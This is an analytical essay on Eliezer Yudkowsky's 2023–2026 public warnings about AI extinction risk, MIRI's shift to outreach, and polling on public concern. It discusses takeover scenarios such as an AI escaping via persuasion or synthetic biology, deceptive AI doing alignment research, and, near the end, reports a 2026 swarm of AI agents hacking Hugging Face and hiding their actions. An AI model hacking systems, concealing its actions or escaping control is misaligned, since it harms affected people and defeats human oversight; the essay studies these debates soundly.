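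Patel asked whether human text at least improved the odds. Yudkowsky said it might make a good outcome ten times more likely, or "0% instead of 0%". Patel objected that telling people to be wary is different from telling them there is no hope.

The actor comparison was his best reply. It gives good reason for wariness, because a convincing imitation reveals little about the imitator's motives. But it does not establish what those motives are, or that a system trained to predict text has any. For that, Yudkowsky relied on the claim that most goals such a system might acquire would leave no room for people if it pursued them with enough intelligence. He rejected Patel's counter-examples because each required too many specific details to be true at once. That is a fair objection to any one story in which humanity survives, but Patel had offered his as one of many possible stories, and the unlikelihood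 of each does not show that survival is unlikely.

MIRI says in its list of media appearances that the interview contains some good discussion but "isn't the best first introduction to the topic". An Effective Altruism Forum reader said it was the most accessible introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking they had seen, and that it had taught them his views more efficiently than his posts had. That reader already knew the posts, so MIRI may still be right about beginners.

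### Logan Bartlett and fixing problems later

Bartlett is a software investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures, and he makes his podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show, for entrepreneurs and investors. In the notes to the episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*, he wrote that he hoped to "bridge the divide" between people who expect disaster and people who think AI is "not a big deal". The podcast directory Metacast lists the episode's length as three hours and 18 minutes.

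About two hours in, they discussed whether the industry could develop AI first and fix the problems afterwards. Investors have good reason to ask this, because technology companies usually work that way. Yudkowsky had given his answer at TED in April. He repeated that the first serious failure would kill everyone, and argued that an AI clever enough to be truly dangerous will differ in important ways from the weaker systems on which engineers have practised. A method that worked on those systems could fail the first time it mattered. The answer therefore depends mainly on how much engineers can learn from the weaker systems. Companies can learn from dangerous behaviour only if it appears in a mild form before a system is able to defeat humanity.

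One version of "fix it later" has weaker AIs do the alignment research. Yudkowsky had rejected this on Fridman's podcast, because people train these systems by approving or disapproving of their answers, so the systems learn to produce whatever people approve of. A listener replied that sometimes people will approve only a true answer. If someone asks for the cube root of 148,877, anyone can check the answer, so only 53 is acceptable. The listener also argued that even a partial answer helps. If the Wright brothers had received an incomplete explanation of how wings produce lift, their experiments would have exposed the gap and they could have asked again.

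Another listener answered that alignment proposals are much harder to check than sums, and that the AI might be deceptive. Both examples depend on safe testing. Anyone can multiply 53 by itself twice, and the Wright brothers could test one wing and then build another. Researchers can test an alignment method on weak systems, but they cannot safely find out whether it fails on a superintelligence, the case that worried Yudkowsky.

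On its list, MIRI calls this interview "possibly the best multi-hour video introduction to AI risk". Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team wrote in the institute's newsletter that MIRI considered it the best "on substance" of the podcast appearances by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI was judging its own side's performance, and it was judging how fully Yudkowsky had made the case, not how many investors he had persuaded.

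### The TED talk

Yudkowsky began his TED talk by saying he had learned only on Friday that he needed to be there. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, told the audience that the invitation had gone out just days before, according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. In the same session, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed off new features of ChatGPT, and Gary Marcus called for an international agency to govern AI.

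Yudkowsky had six minutes and no slides. He said that he had more or less founded the field of alignment and thought he had failed. He said that nobody understood how modern AI worked and that companies would eventually build something smarter than humanity. His "wild guess" was that this would take "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", the network design behind ChatGPT. He had no time to answer every hopeful view, so he pointed out that none had become a scientific consensus and that nobody had a real engineering plan for him to criticise. He reused the chess comparison from Bankless to explain why he could not say how an AI would defeat humanity. He asked for the worldwide ban he had proposed in TIME and said he did not expect to get it.

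The talk was so short that it had to leave out important steps. Yudkowsky asserted that training by approval would not produce a mind that goes on wanting good things once it is smarter than its trainers, and referred listeners to his written list for the reasons. The host then asked about two of the gaps, starting with how an AI could get out of the computer and command real resources. Yudkowsky replied that people in the eleventh century could build an air conditioner from a modern design and still be surprised by the cold air, because they would not know the physics. He suggested extreme persuasiveness and synthetic biology as possible methods. The host also asked why an AI without envy or anger would attack anyone. Yudkowsky said that a system that always wants more of something will keep using up material, and could kill everyone as a side effect. A LessWrong reader thought that the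 talk had presupposed too much, and inferred from the questions that the audience was still wondering how something without a body could do harm.

The audience laughed several times. Yudkowsky intended at least one of the laughs, when he said that AIs would certainly be smarter than he was and pulled a stupid face. Forum readers disagreed about the others: some heard nervous titters, while one thought they came where a TED speaker would normally pause for a joke. Several of these readers said the talk ended with a standing ovation. Cool Hunting, a design website, reported that only a handful of people had stood for Brockman.

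Accounts from the conference suggest that the audience took Yudkowsky's warning seriously but did not adopt his view. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reported that most people raised their hands when asked whether AI excited them, and most did so again when asked whether it scared them. Leberecht (2023), in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, described "astonished faces" among the 1,800 attendees. At a private dinner the next day, the host asked about 150 guests whether they were "only concerned" about AI, and one person raised a hand. About half raised theirs for "only excited". Nobody had polled the guests before the talk, so it is unclear whether it changed any minds, but they were clearly not in despair. Leberecht found the enthusiasts on stage less convincing than Yudkowsky, who seemed to be already grieving.

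Most people could not see the talk for months. In early May a TEDx account, belonging to one of the local events that use TED's name, posted the video without warning. bayesed (2023) shared the link on LessWrong in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, along with a tweet in which Yudkowsky called the talk "my Sudden Unexpected TED Talk". The leak did some damage because TEDx has less prestige than TED, and one reader who took it for a TEDx talk called it perhaps the worst they had seen. The video soon disappeared, and the official version followed in July. It runs ten and a half minutes on TED's site, including the questions.

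Marcus later reviewed the speakers' predictions in *TED, AI, and the test of time*. He wrote that Yudkowsky had warned that AI would inevitably kill everyone, but "so far it hasn't". This is a weak test of the talk, since Yudkowsky had said that nobody could calculate when superhuman AI would arrive.

### The argument over the spokesman

The leaked talk set off an argument on LessWrong about whether Yudkowsky should be making the case in public. One reader, who said Yudkowsky was the reason they worked in the field, wrote that having him as the face of the movement would be "devastating". The reader found him condescending, thought this drove people to look for reasons to disagree, and wanted him to improve quickly or step aside. They feared that AI safety would become polarised, with experts on both sides too angry for governments to act.

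As evidence, the reader said that opponents quoted Yudkowsky with more irritation than they showed towards other prominent figures, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Another reader asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky's manner was the cause, since the loudest voice in a debate attracts the most irritation anyway. This second reader thought Hinton was more divisive because he made politically coded remarks. Both readers were relying only on their impressions.

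A defender argued that Yudkowsky's lack of polish had helped him at TED. Yudkowsky had shown emotion and spoken bluntly, the defender said, and the audience could see that he was not seeking status, whereas a smoother speaker might have seemed to have a motive. The critic called this "an excellent point", agreed that the talk had not sounded condescending, and decided that the real problem might be Yudkowsky's manner in conversation.

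A sympathiser provides better evidence for that narrower complaint. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the discussion site The Motte, a listener mostly convinced by Yudkowsky called his appearance on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, a "train wreck". When Roberts asked why AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky told him to explain why it would not, so that Yudkowsky could pick the explanation apart. The conversation went on like this, and Yudkowsky never set out his case. The listener advised him to prepare a five-minute version without jargon and rehearse it on people who had never heard of him. The listener thought he had done much better with Patel, who knew enough to ask good questions. Listeners to the Fridman interview had also complained that he assumed too much knowledge, and viewers again called him confusing when he later appeared on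 the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast.

The case against his clothes and credentials is weaker. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer asked him to stop making public appearances altogether, citing a steampunk outfit he had worn in an online debate, a news article illustrated with his sparkly hat, and his lack of a high-school diploma. The writer also cited a poll on a Reddit forum for followers of Sam Harris, in which 300 of 571 people (53 per cent) said that nobody should take Yudkowsky seriously. The respondents were self-selected and the poll did not collect their reasons, so it cannot show whether his clothes or education affected their views.

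Defenders could point to the size and range of his audiences. By July MIRI's list also included Bloomberg, the Spectator and a podcast with Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman. These invitations show that hosts found him interesting, but not whether listeners believed him. Others valued his candour. One of Fridman's listeners argued that he must be sincere, because if he is right nobody will be left to give him credit. Another agreed that he was sincere but noted that his position had brought him more influence than a conventional one would have. A writer who gave talks to teachers about AI suggested that everyone should say what they really think, and that the movement should choose its speakers partly by how well they communicate. The movement could then stay candid without making Yudkowsky its main speaker.

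Some readers wanted fewer interviews and more careful writing. In *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, a LessWrong thread about the Patel interview, one reader wished Yudkowsky had spent the time on a complete paper, with definitions, references and open peer review, that critics could cite and attack. The reader had searched the transcript for new arguments and found the spoken English hard to follow. The dispute with Quintin Pope over the Bankless interview supports the request, because Yudkowsky objected there to criticism of an unscripted talk. He preferred that critics address his written list, but that was a blog post rather than a paper. In January 2024 MIRI published a report in which Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen argued that AI capable of large-scale scientific research would probably pursue unwanted goals. The report gave critics a fuller written argument to answer, but it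 came nine months after the Patel interview and Yudkowsky was not a co-author.

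## Effects on public debate and on MIRI, 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky's appearances had their clearest effect on his own institute. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in a strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. He cited the response to the Bankless interview and the TIME op-ed as one reason. The effect of the interview and op-ed on the wider public is much harder to establish, because they came out within months of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and warnings from far more eminent scientists.

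### MIRI's change of strategy

Bourgon mainly wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI would use its communications to support that aim and would continue some research. If governments were not ready for a halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. He thought such efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but considered every other plan he knew of worse.

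He explained that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, which suggested that less time remained for alignment research. The public and policymakers had also been more willing to listen than MIRI had predicted, and by its account the op-ed was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week. He wrote that MIRI had until recently placed more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, and that the "moderate success" of its communications had helped to reverse that. But MIRI's main research programme had already failed by 2020, and it had found nothing to replace it. If MIRI had had a research plan it believed in, the publicity might not have changed its priorities.

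MIRI's budget shows that it shifted money to outreach without becoming much larger. In its appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) counted about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and projected spending $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research in 2026. The research figure includes most of its work on AI governance, and MIRI described its remaining in-house alignment research as a small amount. Its total spending was about $7.1 million in 2025, within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024.

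One staff member dissented in the strategy update itself. They thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. They wanted MIRI to make technical arguments, preferably with experimental support, to government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, whereas Bourgon's plan relied on more philosophical arguments to the public. They also thought that influencing the companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. No government has agreed to a halt since then, so their doubts about regulation look sound, but nobody knows whether the companies would have been more responsive.

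Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change. One critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". There is some anecdotal support for the second prediction. The MIT student who wrote about "Death with Dignity" in 2022 had seen it put two friends off AI work. How much such losses matter depends on whether alignment research could succeed in time. MIRI thought it could not, so it believed it had little to lose, but someone who thinks alignment is solvable would consider the loss of any researcher serious. Another reader asked why an institute that wanted to convince decision-makers still published its main views on LessWrong and not in peer-reviewed journals. A third replied that journals are too slow, and the questioner pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades.

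MIRI's later descriptions make the outreach sound more planned than it was. On its list of media appearances, MIRI dates its "strategy pivot" to early 2023. Stewart wrote that Yudkowsky "kicked off our new wave of public outreach" with the op-ed and the TED talk, which leaves out the earlier Bankless interview. But Yudkowsky was on sabbatical when he spoke to Bankless, and he had only a day to write the op-ed and a few days to prepare the TED talk. Probably he accepted invitations as they came, the response surprised his colleagues, and they built a strategy around it during the rest of the year. Bourgon's reasoning fits this order of events, because he treated the public's response as news that had changed MIRI's mind.

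### Other causes of the 2023 shift

In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) credited ChatGPT's success with starting much of the conversation about AI risk after 2022. MIRI has never claimed that Yudkowsky changed the public debate by himself. ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. Yudkowsky's op-ed was a reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter, which had already put the idea of pausing AI development in the news.

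Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three most cited researchers in AI, also began to warn the public that year. Bourgon thought their statements "seemed pivotal". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues judged that the statement attracted the most attention of the public warnings.

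These signatories, who included the field's leading scientists and the heads of the companies building the technology, were harder for a politician to dismiss than Yudkowsky, a writer who left school after eighth grade. The sentence was easy to sign because it committed nobody to a policy. Yudkowsky's distinctive contribution in 2023 was his demand for an indefinite worldwide ban, which governments did not take up.

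He may have had more influence through people he had persuaded earlier. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile, many AI leaders have cited his ideas, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Some of the people who made extinction a respectable subject in 2023 may therefore have learned about it years earlier from him or his readers. But that influence would have come from two decades of writing for specialists, so it is little evidence of what he achieved on podcasts.

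### Senator Schumer's question

Bourgon's favourite example of the change came from the United States Senate. On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a forum on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, called it the eighth of nine forums on AI. The series followed from policy objectives he had announced in June, as Miller (2023) explains in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. Schumer began by giving the seventeen participants thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". Some told reporters that it was "surreal" to hear p(doom) discussed in a Senate forum. Bourgon, who took part, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

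The question shows that the vocabulary of a small technical community had reached one of the most powerful politicians in the country. Yudkowsky was not necessarily responsible, since people throughout the field used the term and Bengio was also at the forum. Schumer also invited people who did not share MIRI's view. The list in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, includes Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, another participant, Omaar, urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims.

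Asking people for a probability of catastrophe also did not mean accepting a high one. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that Schumer had found some participants less alarmed about catastrophe than he expected, and that lawmakers' plans for regulation were still vague. Yudkowsky came to dislike quoting such figures. "Stop making up these numbers," he told the New York Times in 2025.

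### How many Americans think of AI

The best evidence about the general public comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which also tested the op-ed on readers in April 2023. In five surveys, it has asked Americans the same question as in that test, to name three events that could cause human extinction, and counted those who mention AI unprompted. It accepts "robots" and "computers" as answers but not "technology". The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in December 2025. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the result of a further survey in 2026.

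The open-ended question avoids a common problem with polls, in which people agree that something is worrying once a pollster suggests it. But each survey has only about 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, whose users are not a random sample of Americans. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly three to five percentage points. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result, called the method rough, noted that some participants did not take the questions seriously, and did not consider the 24 per cent figure very meaningful by itself. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, because the Observatory has kept asking the same question in the same way. A person who lists AI may still think that extinction is very unlikely.

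The Existential Risk Observatory also miscalculated the growth in its first comparison. It described the rise from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent (unrounded) as growth of 178 per cent. The rise was about 78 per cent, because the second figure is 178 per cent of the first. The Observatory suggested news coverage of ChatGPT as the cause, and at least 80 per cent of participants in each group had heard of the chatbot.

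The timing offers little evidence that Yudkowsky's appearances changed public opinion. Bankless and the op-ed came out between the first two surveys, but so did GPT-4 and the pause letter, and ChatGPT was spreading throughout. The share rose by three points over the following year, which included the Bartlett interview, the TED video and the extinction statement, but that rise could be chance. The larger increases came after April 2024. Yudkowsky's 2025 book came out during the first of them, but that interval lasted twenty months and much else happened in it. The Observatory's author suspected that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and from the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, when AI agents escaped their developers' control.

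### Whether warnings of extinction lead to action

Awareness of AI risk may not turn into political pressure. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work on communicating AI risk and accept that the danger of extinction is real, argued in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. In various polls, about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but the figure was not rising, and very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction". Their explanation was that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore thought the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky's book, might catch people's attention but then be dismissed by most of them.

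A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about extinction had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of six.

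This is good evidence against opening a petition with human extinction. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's media outreach, because the method only ranks messages against one another, and a message can come last and still persuade some people. A sentence in a survey is also very different from a three-hour interview. The experiment did not test the psychological explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues also differ from Yudkowsky in their aims. They expect people worried about jobs and children to demand rules that also reduce the larger risks, while he wants a worldwide halt that might have to be enforced by war, which would be hard to justify to anyone whose main worry is employment.

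A small study of a longer presentation found a larger shift in opinion. In March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35 and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most people, and Soares was studying the effect of his own speech. Still, the results suggest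 that the argument can make newcomers who hear it in full more worried, at least in the short term, and that it has less effect on people who know the counter-arguments.

### The 2025 book

By 2025 public alarm had faded. The notes to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast episode with Soares, describe how people started using AI for work and birthday parties and "moved on". According to DT Next, "doomer" had become an insult in Washington. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces a magazine feature whose author asked leading figures in the movement whether recent political setbacks had changed their minds.

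Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments could still prevent it. Unlike Yudkowsky's 2023 appearances, the book was part of a planned campaign, which included endorsements, a book tour, an online supplement and a draft treaty. Yudkowsky also responded to some of the earlier criticism of his style. He swapped his golden top hat for a newsboy cap, and Soares heavily cut the text, telling the New York Times that Yudkowsky had written far more than ended up in the book.

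The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its supporters ranged from Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke to Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress. Reviewers were sharply divided. One forum commenter, drawing on Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine, complained that Yudkowsky had never explained a basic change in his thinking. Around 2015 he still thought symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, was the more likely route to AGI, but his case was now about deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT.

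MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but thought it was too early to judge the overall effect. It was still looking for someone to measure which of its communications worked. When a reader asked how MIRI identified its successes, an employee replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk" and gave no measure. *Today might be my last birthday*, by an AI safety advocate, reports that officials had become easier to reach and credits the extinction statement, Hinton's reputation and the book's endorsements. The endorsements may have mattered more in those meetings than the book's argument did. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize".

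The book also led to an interview with Ezra Klein, the New York Times podcaster, who was sceptical but sympathetic. Klein suggested that developers can already get AI to do roughly what they want most of the time, and could keep correcting it as it improves. One LessWrong reader called the episode close to ideal for outsiders, and another knew someone with no previous opinion who found it convincing. Several others thought Yudkowsky had answered with analogies whose relevance Klein could not see. Yudkowsky had an answer to Klein, having argued on Bartlett's podcast that corrections to weak systems may fail on a stronger one that nobody can safely retrain. Listeners who complained that he was hard to follow may not have realised that he was disputing Klein's main point.

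### The charge that he sped AI up

Some people think Yudkowsky's warnings brought about the thing he feared. In February 2023, the month of the Bankless interview, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding. Yudkowsky's role in that funding is well documented. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky also inspired one of the founders. Altman has separately called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

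It is hard to deny that Yudkowsky helped these companies, and he himself regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster. Nobody can check whether he did more than anyone else, and DeepMind might have found another investor. One forum reader thought the outcome was better than the alternatives, because AGI might otherwise have come from financial firms or from companies that cared less about safety. Altman was describing Yudkowsky's influence on founders and investors, which came years before the op-ed. By 2023 the companies were already convinced that AGI was worth building. If anything, this history gave Yudkowsky a reason to address the public, since some of the powerful people who had heard his warning first had responded by starting AI companies.

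### Renewed attention in 2026

The argument reached a larger audience in 2026, mainly because of events that year. In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares's warnings had reached more people since then. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two before leaving, which suggests that MIRI had some standing with worried staff at AI companies. But Soares had advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting, and later said he was glad that Coxon had ignored the advice.

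Soares has not softened the part of the 2023 message that caused the most trouble. He told an interviewer that he could imagine supporting airstrikes on data centres in Canada that had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. He was somewhat encouraged by the Hugging Face attack, which had publicly illustrated part of his case and apparently caused no permanent damage.

The agents' behaviour in the attack made the danger feel real to at least one reader after the book had failed to. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from 2026, describes how its writer read Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism in 2022 and found it convincing, though it "didn't feel that real". The writer later drifted towards more moderate views and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. Years of reading Yudkowsky may still have affected how the writer understood the agents' behaviour.
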